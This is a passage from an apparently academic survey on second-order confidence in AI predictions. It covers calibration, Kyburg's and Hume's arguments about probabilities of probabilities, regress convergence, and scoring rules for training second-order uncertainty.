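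If a loss predictor has a mean squared error lower by α than the model's own estimate of its loss, then the places where the two estimates differ reveal a multicalibration failure of at least α/2. Conversely, with a suitable measure of the failure, someone who has found one of size β can build a loss predictor that reduces the mean squared error by at least β². A selector that predicts the model's errors better than the model's confidence does therefore also identifies a calibration failure.

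The exception is 50% confidence, where the squared error is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong, so anyone can predict it without knowing if the confidence is accurate.

Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on records of credit defaults and bank marketing, with six types of model and four types of loss predictor. The loss predictors had the largest advantage on the models that were worst calibrated within groups. On models that were well calibrated overall, they had almost no advantage, even within individual groups.

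### Three meanings of second-order confidence

Second-order confidence is an assessment of how reliable a given confidence is. Researchers use similar terms for three different things, which have different sources and need different evidence.

A model can report on its own confidence, as in "I'm 95% sure, but I don't trust that figure much". Psychologists count the answer as the first level and ordinary confidence in it as the second. *AwarenessBench* (2026) follows this convention. It has models answer 453 questions and state their confidence, scores the accuracy of that confidence separately from the answers, and calls the ability to judge confidence accurately second-order metacognition. A selector needs a judgement one level higher, about whether to rely on the stated confidence for a given question.

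Second-order confidence can also be an evaluator's statistical estimate. Suppose an evaluator checks 100 of the accepted answers and finds 84 right. A 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of all such answers runs from about 75% to 91%. The model's stated confidence of 95% is above this range, so the evaluator has good evidence of overconfidence without asking the model about itself. Dong and Shinnou's error bounds are estimates of this type.

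The third meaning is a probability distribution over probabilities. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) calls a distribution over outcomes, such as 84% right and 16% wrong, a first-order distribution. A second-order distribution assigns probabilities to first-order distributions. For example, it might give an 80% chance that the model's accuracy on some group of questions is 95%, and a 20% chance that it is 40%. A more concentrated second-order distribution means more certainty about the accuracy.

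Even this doesn't give an obvious single measure of how certain someone is. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, doesn't depend on which values the probabilities belong to. If the 20% chance were of 94% accuracy instead of 40%, the entropy would be the same, though the user would have almost nothing to worry about. Variance does differ between these cases, but it isn't highest when every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which is arguably when the user knows least.

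A model can report complete certainty in its 95% confidence, or produce a distribution tightly concentrated around 95%, even when the evaluator's interval excludes that figure. The self-report and the distribution describe beliefs about the confidence. Of the three, only the evaluator's estimate has to be based on checked answers.

### Can one number replace both levels?

If 83.7% of the accepted answers are right, the user can simply relabel each of them 84% and ignore the separate confidence levels. The accepted answers are then calibrated to within rounding.

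Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, makes the general argument. He compares a coin that is almost certainly fair with a guess that someone in a blue suit will choose a blue tie. We might put the chance of the blue tie at 80% but be no more than 50% confident in that figure. It is tempting to record the difference between the two cases as a probability of a probability. Kyburg argues that a decision doesn't need it. If hypothesis i has probability qᵢ and gives an outcome w the probability Pᵢ(w), the probability to bet with is

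P(w) = Σ qᵢ Pᵢ(w).

A person who bet at any other odds would be open to a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

An accepted answer has a 270/340 chance, or 79.4%, of being kind A. The formula gives 0.794 × 0.95 + 0.206 × 0.40 = 0.837. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three. At the single figure of 0.837, accepting an answer is worth 0.35 points on average. If we keep the levels apart, accepting is worth 0.80 points for kind A and −1.40 for kind B. Weighted by the chance of each kind, these also average 0.35, so the reply works for a single bet.

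It works because the user knows how accurate the model is on each kind of question, how common each kind is and how often the selector confuses them. Checking a sample of answers from the trusted subset measures the combined effect of all three, but the result holds only while they stay the same. If kind A falls from 30% to 10% of the questions, the correct label for the trusted subset falls from 84% to 67.5%. When Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly altered pictures, the selectors fell further short of the ideal one, so error rates measured in one setting may not apply in another.

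Relabelling also leaves the 70 answers of kind B in the trusted subset, because it changes the accepted answers' confidence but not which answers the selector accepts.

#### When the model supplies the error rates

Now suppose nobody has checked the selector, and we rely on the model's own estimate of how well it can tell A from B. The estimate is that it classifies 99% of each kind correctly, but the true figure is 90%. Based on that estimate, the accepted answers should include 297 of kind A and 7 of kind B, so the model changes their stated confidence to 94%. Only 84% are right. The two-level calculation has lowered the stated confidence by one point and left it ten points too high.

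This mistake doesn't violate Kyburg's condition. The 94% is the correct average of the model's probabilities, so no one could trap the model in a set of contradictory bets, but it would lose more bets than its probabilities imply. The condition requires only that the probabilities agree with one another, while calibration requires them to match how often the answers are right. Asking the model how sure it is of the 99% and averaging that in would produce another number that could be miscalibrated in the same way.

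Confidence can also be unreliable for the high-confidence answers that a cautious user would accept. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter model gave high confidence to wrong answers more often than the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions did, which made its confidence less reliable at the strictest thresholds.

Some systems have a second output trained to predict the errors of the first. Gollakota and colleagues show that, at the end of training, a classifier of this type must be in one of two states. Either the second output is hardly better than the error estimate implied by the confidence, or the confidence is miscalibrated in a way that the second output could be used to correct. This partly supports the idea that confidence about confidence adds nothing to the confidence itself, since the second output would be redundant once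 the confidence was fully corrected. But checked answers are needed to find out whether the confidence still needs correcting.

### What one number leaves out

A probability can be good enough for one prediction and badly wrong for another. *Safe Probability* (2016) argues that this is harmless if people use the probability only for the predictions it suits. The 84% suits a bet on one answer picked at random from the trusted subset, but it may be a poor guide to how many errors a batch of answers will contain.

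Suppose a user has 100 questions, all of the same kind, and the selector accepts or rejects the whole batch. If 30% of batches are of kind A, the error rates above give an accepted batch roughly an 80% chance of being 95% reliable and a 20% chance of being 40% reliable. Its average reliability is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%. The table compares this batch with 100 independent answers that each have an 84% chance of being right.

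| | 100 independent answers at 84% | One batch that is 95% or 40% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number wrong | 16 | 16 |
| Standard deviation | 3.7 | 22.2 |
| Chance of 10 or fewer wrong | 6% | 79% |
| Chance of more than 40 wrong | below 1 in 10 million | 20% |

If every error costs the same and the costs simply add up, the expected cost is the same in both cases. But if a business can absorb 20 errors and not 60, the batch has a one in five chance of ruining it, while the independent answers carry little risk.

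The two cases also call for different responses to new evidence. Suppose the user checks five answers and all five are right. If the answers are independent and their accuracy is known, the estimate for the other 95 stays at 84%. If the whole batch shares one unknown reliability, the chance that it is the reliable kind rises from 80% to 99.7%, and the estimate for the remaining answers rises to about 95%. If three of the five are wrong instead, the estimate for that batch falls to about 41%. A user who knows only the 84% figure can't tell which case applies, and so can't tell whether checking a few answers would improve the estimate for the rest.

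*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) makes the same point with a coin. One forecaster thinks each toss independently has a two-thirds chance of heads. Another thinks the coin has a two-thirds chance of always landing heads and a one-third chance of always landing tails. They agree about any single toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a chance of 1 in 59,049 and the second gives it a chance of 1 in 3. Scoring their forecasts one toss at a time would never distinguish them.

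*The Neural Testbed* (2021) therefore scores forecasting methods on groups of ten outcomes as well as on single outcomes, and reports clear differences between methods on the groups. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that in some decision problems, a method can give the best possible probability for every single outcome and still lead to choices no better than random.

This doesn't refute Kyburg, who acknowledges that looking only at the separate probabilities can lose information. He proposes replacing the two levels with one joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of hypothesis and outcome. For the batch, that distribution would show that the answers tend to be good or bad together. The user's beliefs can therefore be written down without the two levels, but they must still include the dependence between answers, which the single figure of 84% omits.

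### What an independent signal adds

A second check can reduce the selector's mistakes if it uses information that the first doesn't. Suppose it examines the 340 accepted answers and, like the first, classifies 90% of each kind correctly. If the two checks make mistakes independently, the second keeps 243 answers of kind A and 7 of kind B, and 93.5% of these are right. If it uses the same information and makes the same mistakes, it keeps all 340 and the accuracy stays at 83.7%. Testing the second check alone would not distinguish between these two cases.

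Gollakota and colleagues rank loss predictors by the information available to them. The most limited use only the model's confidence, which can't separate A from B. Others also use the question, or the model's internal representation of it. In principle, a powerful enough predictor could compute that representation from the question, so providing it saves work but adds no information. Sources outside the model can add information. For example, a hospital that uses someone else's X-ray classifier may have the patient's history and a doctor's observations, which the classifier never had. The classifier's confidence could be as good as its X-rays allow and still be wrong for groups of patients that the hospital can identify.

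The signals that Fisch and colleagues give their selector include the average distance between a new example and its nearest neighbours in the training data. A large distance can mean that the model was trained on little relevant data, even if its confidence is high. But they measure distance in the model's internal representation. If the model represents an unfamiliar example much like a familiar one, both its confidence and the distance could mislead the selector.

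A second model is another possible signal. Part of the thesis *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) uses a small model's decision when it aligns with what a larger model would predict, and passes other inputs to the larger model. This aims to preserve the larger model's level of reliability, so a user still has to find out how reliable that model is. The image classifiers that Rabanser and Papernot tested were best at selecting which answers to accept when they averaged five networks trained from different starting points. Averaging can change which answers rank highest, while rescaling one network's confidence mostly can't.

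Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, use a mathematical model of how people judge their own decisions to explain why independence matters. They treat judging your own decision as the same calculation as judging someone else's. An actor uses a noisy internal signal to decide whether something is moving left or right. An evaluator sees the decision, has their own noisy signal, and works out the chance that the decision was right. The result depends on the noise in each signal and on the correlation between them. When people judge themselves, the actor and the evaluator are two processes in one brain.

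If the actor and the evaluator use exactly the same signal, the evaluator's confidence can't fall below 50%, because the actor has already chosen the direction that the signal favours. The evaluator therefore never rates a decision as probably wrong. A separate signal makes it possible to detect errors. Suppose the two signals have independent noise and each would give the right direction 84% of the time. According to the model's equations, the evaluator's confidence would fall below 50% for 57% of the wrong decisions and 3% of the right ones. Rejecting these would keep 88% of the decisions and raise accuracy among those kept from 84% to 92%. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, the evaluator detects fewer errors as the signals become more correlated, and none when they are identical.

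The evaluator also has to know how the two signals are related. Fleming and Daw show that wrong beliefs about the noise or the correlation lead to overconfidence or underconfidence. For instance, an evaluator that believes the signals are independent when they are the same counts the same evidence twice. If the signal was so weak that the decision had only a 52.5% chance of being right, this evaluator would put the chance at 85%. A language model that reviews its own answer could make the same mistake by treating its agreement with itself as independent confirmation. Fleming and Daw leave open how an evaluator learns the true noise and correlation.

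## Whether an endless series of doubts destroys confidence

If every judgement of reliability needs a further judgement to back it up, someone who asks how far to trust a selector will never finish checking. If each further judgement also took away some confidence, an endless series of them could leave none. Philosophers have argued about this since the eighteenth century, usually with examples of people doing arithmetic.

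### Hume's argument

Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), starts from the fact that the rules of arithmetic are certain but people make mistakes in applying them. Anyone who finishes a calculation should therefore consider how often they have got such things right before, and be no surer of the result than that record allows. Hume then applies the same reasoning to judgements of probability:

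1. A person considers a question and reaches some degree of confidence in an answer.
2. They have been wrong before, so they assess their own reliability and adjust their confidence.
3. That assessment is also the work of a fallible mind, so reason obliges them to allow for a mistake in it too.
4. Even if this third judgement is favourable, it is only probable. It weakens the original confidence a little more, and is itself open to a fourth doubt.
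5. The doubts never end, and nothing finite can survive an endless series of reductions. The result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

Hume did not think anyone ends up in this state. Nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe, and after the first couple of steps the reasoning becomes so strained that it hardly affects what we believe. He took this as a sign that belief is closer to feeling than to reasoning, but he found no error in the argument.

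He also rejected the quick reply that the argument defeats itself by using reason to discredit reason. On his account, the argument starts with as much authority as reason has and loses it at the same rate, so both would dwindle to nothing together.

### Multiplying the doubts, or averaging over them

Suppose each judgement in the series has a 95% chance of being sound, and a mistake at any level always makes the level below it wrong. The answer is then right only if every judgement is sound, so confidence after n levels is 0.95ⁿ. It falls to 60% after ten levels and to 0.6% after a hundred. In *Hume’s Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican compares this pattern to an accumulator bet, which pays only if every prediction in a series comes true.

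But a bad assessment doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. Someone can misjudge their skill at arithmetic and still add up correctly. Kyburg's formula for combining two levels, an instance of the law of total probability, allows for this by averaging over sound and unsound assessments.

Suppose 95% of answers are right when the assessment is sound and 40% when it isn't, the same figures as for kinds A and B earlier. If the assessment is certainly sound, confidence in the answer is 95%. If it has only a 95% chance of being sound, confidence is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 92.25%. If the same two figures apply at every level, each further doubt changes confidence from x to 0.40 + 0.55x.

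| Levels | Every mistake fatal | Top level certainly sound | Top level certainly unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 92.3% | 62% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 90.7% | 74.1% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 89.4% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 88.9% | 88.7% |
| No end | 0% | 88.9% | 88.9% |

The series converges to 88.9%, the solution of x = 0.40 + 0.55x. The last two columns converge because each level down multiplies the top level's probability by 0.55. By the tenth level its weight is 0.55¹⁰, about 0.25%, so going from complete trust in the tenth judgement to complete distrust would lower confidence in the answer by only a quarter of a percentage point.

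Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, show that this happens quite generally, even if the figures differ from level to level. The change that each further level makes shrinks to zero, while the confidence itself usually settles above zero. They say that Hume wrongly left out the second part of the average, the chance of being right despite an unsound assessment.

The weight of higher levels can fade slowly. In one example, the levels become more and more closely tied together, and the tenth still has a weight of 1/11, or about 9%. If a sound judgement always made the level below right and an unsound one always made it wrong, the top level would keep its full weight however far away it was.

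Even plain multiplication doesn't have to end at zero. If the chance of a mistake started at 5% and halved at every level, the product would settle at about 90%. Thomas Reid, a contemporary critic of Hume, made a similar point in 1785. Robert Fogelin replied on Hume's behalf that the argument works as long as the chance of error stays above some fixed minimum. Millican finds this reasonable, since people are unlikely to become almost infallible when they judge their judgements of their judgements.

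### When extinction means indifference

Millican reads Hume as using a scale on which zero means indifference, equivalent to 50% on the modern scale. He does so because Hume was describing a loss of all belief either way, whereas a modern probability of zero that an answer is right would mean certainty that it is wrong. On this scale, if p past cases are in favour and n are against, the strength of the evidence is (p − n)/(p + n), which is 1 if every case is favourable and zero if they balance.

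The law of total probability does lead to this kind of extinction in one case. If answers are right 95% of the time after a sound assessment and only 5% of the time after an unsound one, the series settles at 50%. A yes-or-no message passed along a line of people behaves this way if each person has a 5% chance of reversing it. After enough people, the message is worthless to whoever hears it.

So the formula alone doesn't refute Hume. In general, if a is the chance of being right after a sound assessment and b the chance after an unsound one, and both are the same at every level, confidence settles at b/(1 − a + b). With a at 95%, confidence settles at 88.9% when b is 40%, 80% when b is 20%, and 50% when b is 5%. A lot depends on whether doubts about one's own reliability resemble a line of messengers. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* Hume discusses long chains of historical testimony and refers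 forward to this argument, but Millican points out that Hume never argues that the two are alike.

Reid also objected that a favourable verdict on one's own reliability should strengthen the first judgement, an objection D. G. C. MacNabb later revived. Hume himself says that a mathematician grows more confident every time he goes over a proof, and still more when his friends approve it. Millican compares this with several witnesses to one event, where even a witness who tells the truth only 51% of the time can add a little support.

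Whether a favourable verdict raises or lowers confidence depends on what the person assumed before. With the 95% and 40% figures, someone who took the assessment for granted would drop from 95% to 92.25% on learning that it has a 95% chance of being sound. Someone who had given it a 50% chance of being sound would rise from 67.5% to the same 92.25%. Hume considers only people who start out too trusting.

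### Savage and Rescher on endless hierarchies

Later critics attacked the hierarchy of probabilities itself. David Miller argued in 1966 that even two levels lead to absurdity. He started from the seemingly obvious principle that if the probability of a statement q is v, we should give q the probability v. Substituting "the probability that q is false" for v then appears to prove that every statement has a probability of one half. Brian Skyrms showed that this substitution is a mistake because v has to be a fixed number, and the probability that q is false varies from one possibility to another.

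In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage worried more broadly that once a theory allows probabilities of probabilities, an endless hierarchy of them seems unavoidable. He thought such a hierarchy was hard to interpret and made the theory less realistic. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that if all we can say is that q has a probability of 0.9, that this statement has a probability of 0.9, and so on forever, we know "effectively nothing about the condition of q".

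Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2011), in *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities*, reply that an endless hierarchy can still give q a definite probability. Their later book works through Rescher's example. Rescher doesn't give the probability of q if the statement about it is false, which the calculation needs, so they set it to 0.3 at every level. The first correction lowers the probability of q from 0.9 to 0.84, the next two lower it to 0.804 and 0.782, and the series converges to 0.75. Philosophers who thought the answer must be 0.9 because that figure appears at every level were therefore wrong.

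Rescher is right, though, that the series as he states it doesn't determine the probability of q. That probability would be about 0.86 if the missing number were 0.6 instead of 0.3, and 0.5 if it were 0.1.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg also answer Savage's complaint that nobody can interpret such a hierarchy. They prove that it has the same mathematical form as a chain of evidence in which each statement supports the one before, and they describe a physical model with coins. With the figures used above, one machine makes coins that land heads 95% of the time, and another makes coins that do so 40% of the time. An assistant mixes coins from both and tosses one at random. If 95% of the assistant's coins come from the first machine, the chance of heads is 92.25%, as in the calculation for two levels. The bias of coins from a second pair of machines determines the share that comes from the first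 machine, a third pair determines the mix for the second pair, and so on.

An endless hierarchy of doubts is in one respect easier to evaluate than a finite one. A finite hierarchy needs a probability for its top level, which has to come from outside the hierarchy. An endless hierarchy has no top level, so if the influence of its higher levels fades, the result depends only on how each level affects the one below.

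### Lehrer's averages

The philosopher Keith Lehrer reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He considered conflicts between methods, such as when one's own reasoning gives one probability and expert consensus gives another. We can assign probabilities to these probabilities, and if those conflict too, we can go up another level. Lehrer proposed using the figures at each level as weights for averaging the figures on the level below. He argued that repeated averaging leads to a single probability, so the regress does no harm.

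For example, suppose one method gives an answer a 90% chance of being right and another gives it 60%. The first method assigns weights of 80% to itself and 20% to the second, for an average of 84%. The second assigns 60% to the first and 40% to itself, for an average of 78%. If the same weights apply at every level, averaging again gives 82.8% and 81.6%, and further averaging brings both closer to 82.5%.

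Repeated averaging can't reduce confidence to nothing, as Hume argued repeated doubt would, because an average never falls below the lowest figure that goes into it. But the figures may never agree. For example, they would stay at 90% and 60% if all the weight in each method's average went to its own figure. Even if the figures converge, they may converge on a wrong one, since the weights can be wrong.

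### Does reason require the next step?

Millican thinks the argument fails before the mathematics becomes relevant, because reason doesn't require us to keep adding levels. His example is someone who has solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the solution is wrong. The natural response is to check the algebra again. Judging one's own reliability becomes useful only if someone offers insurance. If the person has solved 95% of such equations correctly in the past, the insurance is worth up to $50.

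Hume would now have them ask how reliable they are at estimating their reliability. But if they doubt the 95%, they should go back to the records and count again. This third level of doubt helps only if they have information about how accurate such estimates are. Suppose they have made many before and later found them always three points too high. They should then lower the 95% to 92% and pay up to $80. They should still keep the same solution to the equation, which remains far more likely to be right than any alternative. Millican can't think of a realistic case in which a fourth level would be worth considering.

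He adds that Hume's conclusion conflicts with Hume's own method. Hume first tells people to consult their record, but his argument implies that even someone with an excellent record should believe nothing. The argument also assumes that more abstract reflection is more authoritative, although people are usually better at problems they have practised than at judging their own judgement. Hume left the argument out of his *Enquiry* of 1748, and Millican suspects that Hume had recognised what was wrong with it.

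The argument still has many defenders. Ted Morris holds that it is arbitrary to assess our judgements but not those assessments, and dogmatic to stop there unless someone could show that assessments at that stage are infallible. Henry Allison similarly finds no principled stopping point for a reasoner who is fallible but as responsible as possible. Other defenders say that each level widens the margin of error around the probability, which avoids Reid's objection. Millican replies that Hume treats probabilities as definite degrees of belief.

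Morris and Allison also read the argument as demonstrating what would happen if we relied on reason alone, without committing Hume to the result. But Millican argues that this reading can't save the argument, because the demonstration works only if reason requires the endless series, which is the claim in dispute.

Millican has the better answer to the charge that stopping the series of doubts is arbitrary. A record of 95% right answers already includes every past mistake, whatever caused it, so lowering the figure further just because we are fallible would count the same mistakes twice. Someone who stops reassessing when they run out of information has a reason to stop there. Morris is still right that the last assessment could be wrong, and running out of information doesn't make it more accurate.

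### Correcting confidence by a track record

Sherrilyn Roush has worked out a rule for how much a doubt about oneself should change one's confidence. Roush, in *Second Guessing*, imagines a witness who is 95% confident that John is the murderer, having seen the crime at close range. The witness then learns from psychologists that confident eyewitnesses are generally overconfident. According to Roush's rule,

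P(q | my confidence in q is n, and q has objective probability z when I am that confident) = z.

If witnesses who are 95% confident are right 70% of the time, a witness who is 95% confident should lower their confidence to 70%, unless they know something else that affects their reliability. This rule rests on a widely accepted principle that our confidence in a claim should match what we take its objective probability to be. The rule can also raise confidence when people turn out to be too cautious, and it changes nothing when confidence already matches reliability, whereas Hume's doubts can only lower confidence.

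Roush says that her framework gives a principled way of knowing when to stop second-guessing oneself. The framework doesn't support repeating the same correction. Suppose that witnesses who start out 70% confident are right only 55% of the time. The witness who has just gone from 95% to 70% would be wrong to apply this figure and lower their confidence again. The 55% applies to people who started at 70%, and people who started at 95% are still right 70% of the time. Another correction would need new evidence, for example that the psychologists had tested witnesses under much worse conditions.

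The rule conflicts with a principle called Self-Respect, which many philosophers have found undeniable: given that my confidence in q is n, it should be n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* tests this principle with a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when a colleague points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She seems to have good reason to think her confidence is too high. Yet Self-Respect follows from the laws of probability for anyone who knows their own degrees of confidence exactly. Roush keeps the principle only where a person has no other information about how reliable their confidence is.

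A more technical problem concerns forecasters who make a series of predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, A. P. Dawid showed in 1982 that a forecaster with consistent probabilities is not permitted to revise them because of a finite run of results, even if the run strongly suggests miscalibration. Roush's approach avoids this problem by treating the forecaster's reliability as a separate question that evidence can bear on.

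To apply the rule, the witness also has to know how confident they are. Roush (2016) argues in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that people can be wrong about this without being irrational. She follows Frank Ramsey in treating a degree of belief as a readiness to act, which we can measure by the bets someone would accept. People who sincerely deny having any prejudice may still favour some job applicants because of their names, which suggests they are mistaken about what they believe.

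According to a standard argument, anyone mistaken about their own confidence would accept bets that they are certain to lose. Roush compares such a person to someone betting on a coin that has already landed out of sight. A bookmaker who has seen the coin can take the bettor's money, but only because the bettor lacks information. However, not knowing one's own confidence can also make a correction wrong, because a witness who thinks they are 70% confident, but would bet as if they were 95% confident, would look up the wrong figure in the psychologists' results.

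### Where the conditional probabilities come from

The convergence calculation takes the 95% and the 40% as given. If these figures are wrong at every level, the series still converges, but to a wrong answer. Doubt about a single remote level has little effect on the result, but an error at every level can change it substantially. With 80% in place of 95%, for example, the series converges to 66.7% instead of 88.9%.

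Atkinson and Peijnenburg say that these conditional probabilities come from observation and experiment. The mathematics would be the same for bacteria that inherit a trait and for a fairy tale about an inherited power to turn princes into frogs, but biologists have counted how often bacteria have the trait when their parent does and when it doesn't. Atkinson and Peijnenburg give the same reply to Andrew Cling, who objects that an endless chain of reasons justifies nothing unless something connects it to how things are.

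Rescher doubts that the conditional probabilities are enough on their own, because a conditional probability is the ratio of two unconditional ones and we can't establish it if we can't establish them. Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer that some versions of probability theory take conditional probabilities as basic, and that we can question each of them with a further chain of its own. They show that remote levels still lose their influence in the resulting network. But they accept that this won't satisfy a thorough sceptic, and that an opponent could accuse them of replacing one unsupported starting point with infinitely many.

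In practice, hardly anyone has measured these probabilities beyond the first level or two. Rescher himself suggests that we can stop a regress once we have gone far enough for the purpose at hand, and we can calculate how far that is. With the 95% and 40% figures, it takes eight levels to determine confidence in the answer to within one percentage point. If Millican is right, we usually run out of information by the third. Someone who knew the figures for just the first two levels could conclude only that the chance of a right answer was between 62% and 92.3%.

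## Whether second-order confidence can be trained and tested

Hardly anyone has measured how reliable judgements of reliability are, but perhaps a model could learn to estimate this itself. Developers already train models to give accurate probabilities by scoring those probabilities against outcomes. If this training also worked for judgements of how reliable the probabilities are, a model could report a distribution over probabilities, one of the three kinds of second-order confidence. A wide distribution would be a sign that users shouldn't rely on the model's confidence.

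### Why honest probabilities earn the best score

A scoring rule penalizes a stated probability based on the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has probability p of being right and reports c. The expected penalty is

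p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when c = p. If the forecaster believes 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting either 50% or 90%.

Some natural-looking penalties don't encourage accurate confidence reports. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), an answer with a 70% chance of being correct would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for a report of 70% but only 0.30 for a report of 100%. Reporting 100% would minimize the average penalty whenever the chance of being correct was above 50%.

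Developers can train a model's confidence on answers marked only right or wrong, without knowing the true probability that each answer is correct. A proper scoring rule makes this possible because, over many answers, reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest average penalty.

### What goes wrong one level up

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) asked whether minimising a loss can also train a second-order learner, which outputs a distribution Q over probabilities. They used the simplest case, a coin with an unknown chance of heads. By Bayes' rule, a learner that starts by treating every chance of heads as equally likely and then sees 7 heads in 10 tosses should centre Q on about 67%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the standard deviation should be about 1.4 points.

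The coin has one fixed chance of heads and Q describes only what the learner knows, so there is no true Q to compare the learner's with. Bengs and colleagues therefore set two minimal requirements for a loss. As tosses accumulate, the learner's expected uncertainty must never rise and must fall at some point. With unlimited tosses, Q must converge to the coin's true chance of heads.

A common choice of loss takes the ordinary penalty for each probability and averages it over Q. With the Brier score, this average is

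(mean of Q − outcome)² + variance of Q.

The variance only increases the loss, so the learner does best to report none. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, complete certainty that the chance of heads is 70% has an average loss of 0.210, compared with 0.228 for the Bayesian distribution. After a single toss that lands heads, complete certainty that the coin always lands heads has the lowest loss. Bengs and colleagues prove that, however small the sample, complete certainty minimises any convex first-order loss, including the Brier score and the logarithmic loss.

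Several published methods try to prevent this by adding a penalty for certainty. The penalty is a constant λ times a measure of how far Q is from the uniform distribution, which treats every chance as equally likely. With the Brier score, the Q that minimises the total is proportional to

exp(−(θ − f)² ÷ λ),

where θ is a possible chance of heads and f is the share of heads so far. The number of tosses doesn't appear in this formula. If λ is 0.1 and half the tosses were heads, the standard deviation is about 21 points, which would be reasonable after three tosses, but the learner reports it after a million tosses too. If λ is 0.001, the standard deviation is about 2 points, which would be reasonable after 500 tosses, and the learner reports it after ten. The person who chose λ has decided how certain the learner is.

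For a wider class of losses, Bengs and colleagues prove that the learner never becomes certain if λ is above one threshold, and is completely certain from the start if λ is below another. They acknowledge that there may be a range of λ between these thresholds. For the Brier score and a coin there is no such range, since for any fixed λ the formula gives a spread that doesn't shrink with more tosses. Lowering λ as the tosses accumulate would help, but someone would still be setting the learner's uncertainty from outside.

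With the logarithmic loss, the spread also depends on the coin's bias. Even with conclusive evidence that a coin is fair, a learner may still report a wide distribution, because it gains little by concentrating on 50%.

Their simulations support the result about fixed penalties less well than the proofs do. With λ at 10 and a fair coin, the average entropy of Q fell from 9.96 bits after 10 tosses to 4.87 after 100,000, where 0 is complete certainty and 9.97 is the uniform distribution. A penalty for every toss, as in the theorems, would have kept the entropy near 9.97. The figures instead match a single penalty for the whole sample, with which more data reduce the uncertainty, as in ordinary Bayesian learning.

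### Why no other loss would work

These results left open whether someone could invent a better loss. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for a general answer by extending the idea of a proper scoring rule to second-order predictions. If a learner's actual belief is Q and it reports R, its expected loss is

S(R, Q) = the average, over probabilities p drawn from Q and outcomes y drawn from p, of L(R, y).

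The rule is strictly proper if reporting R = Q always has a lower expected loss than any other report.

Bengs and colleagues prove that two kinds of second-order loss cannot be proper. Losses of the first kind are nearly continuous and rank predictions only by the average probability they gave to the actual outcome. Losses of the second kind sometimes give a better score to a prediction that gave the outcome a lower average probability, as losses with a large penalty for certainty do, and also meet a technical condition on the remaining outcomes. Bengs and colleagues say that the two kinds don't cover every loss, and they conclude only that there "seems to be" no suitable one.

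The part of the theorem about continuous losses appears to claim too much. A loss that applies the Brier score to the mean of R and ignores R's spread satisfies the stated conditions, yet it is proper, because no report does better than an honest one. It isn't strictly proper, since every distribution with the same mean scores equally well.

No loss that uses one outcome per prediction can be strictly proper for second-order confidence. Suppose one learner is sure a coin is fair, and another thinks the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Like the two coin forecasters in *From Predictions to Decisions*, they agree about any single toss, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. Under a strictly proper loss, each learner would have a lower expected loss from reporting its own belief than from reporting the other's. This can't be true of both learners when their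 expected losses are identical.

So if a language model says "80%, but I don't trust that figure much", rewards based on marking single answers can train the "80%" but give the model no incentive to be honest about how much it trusts that figure. The argument doesn't rule out second-order distributions that come from Bayes' rule, like the ones in the coin example. But those distributions depend on starting assumptions, and Bengs and colleagues conclude that second-order learning can't avoid such assumptions.

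### Two results for each item

The argument assumes one outcome per prediction, and observing more outcomes per prediction removes the obstacle. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance of success for every item in two groups. In the even group, every item really has a 50% chance. In the split group, half the items are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail, but the model can't tell which are which. With one result per item, about half the results are successes in both groups. The table shows what happens with two independent results per item.

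| Results for an item | Even group | Split group |
|---|---|---|
| Both successes | 25% | 50% |
| One success, one failure | 50% | 0% |
| Both failures | 25% | 50% |

The two results agree half the time in the even group and always in the split group. Ten items are enough to tell the groups apart fairly reliably, since all ten pairs would agree in the even group with a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

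Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, describe the same contrast with X-rays. A model gives a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The scans may be ambiguous, or they may be clear to a doctor while the model can't tell them apart. A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan shows which is the case. A better model could remove the uncertainty only if the scans are clear.

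Pairs can also measure intermediate cases. If an item's true chance of success is p, its two results are both successes with probability p². Averaged over a group,

share of items with two successes = (average p)² + variance of p.

Subtracting the square of the overall success rate therefore leaves the variance of the true chances. This is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in the even group and 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 in the split group.

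### Second-order and higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues turn this into a definition. A higher-order predictor f gives each item x a distribution over probabilities. Let [x] be the set of all items that receive the same distribution as x, and let f*([x]) be the actual distribution of true chances in that set. The predictor is higher-order calibrated if, for every x,

f(x) = f*([x]).

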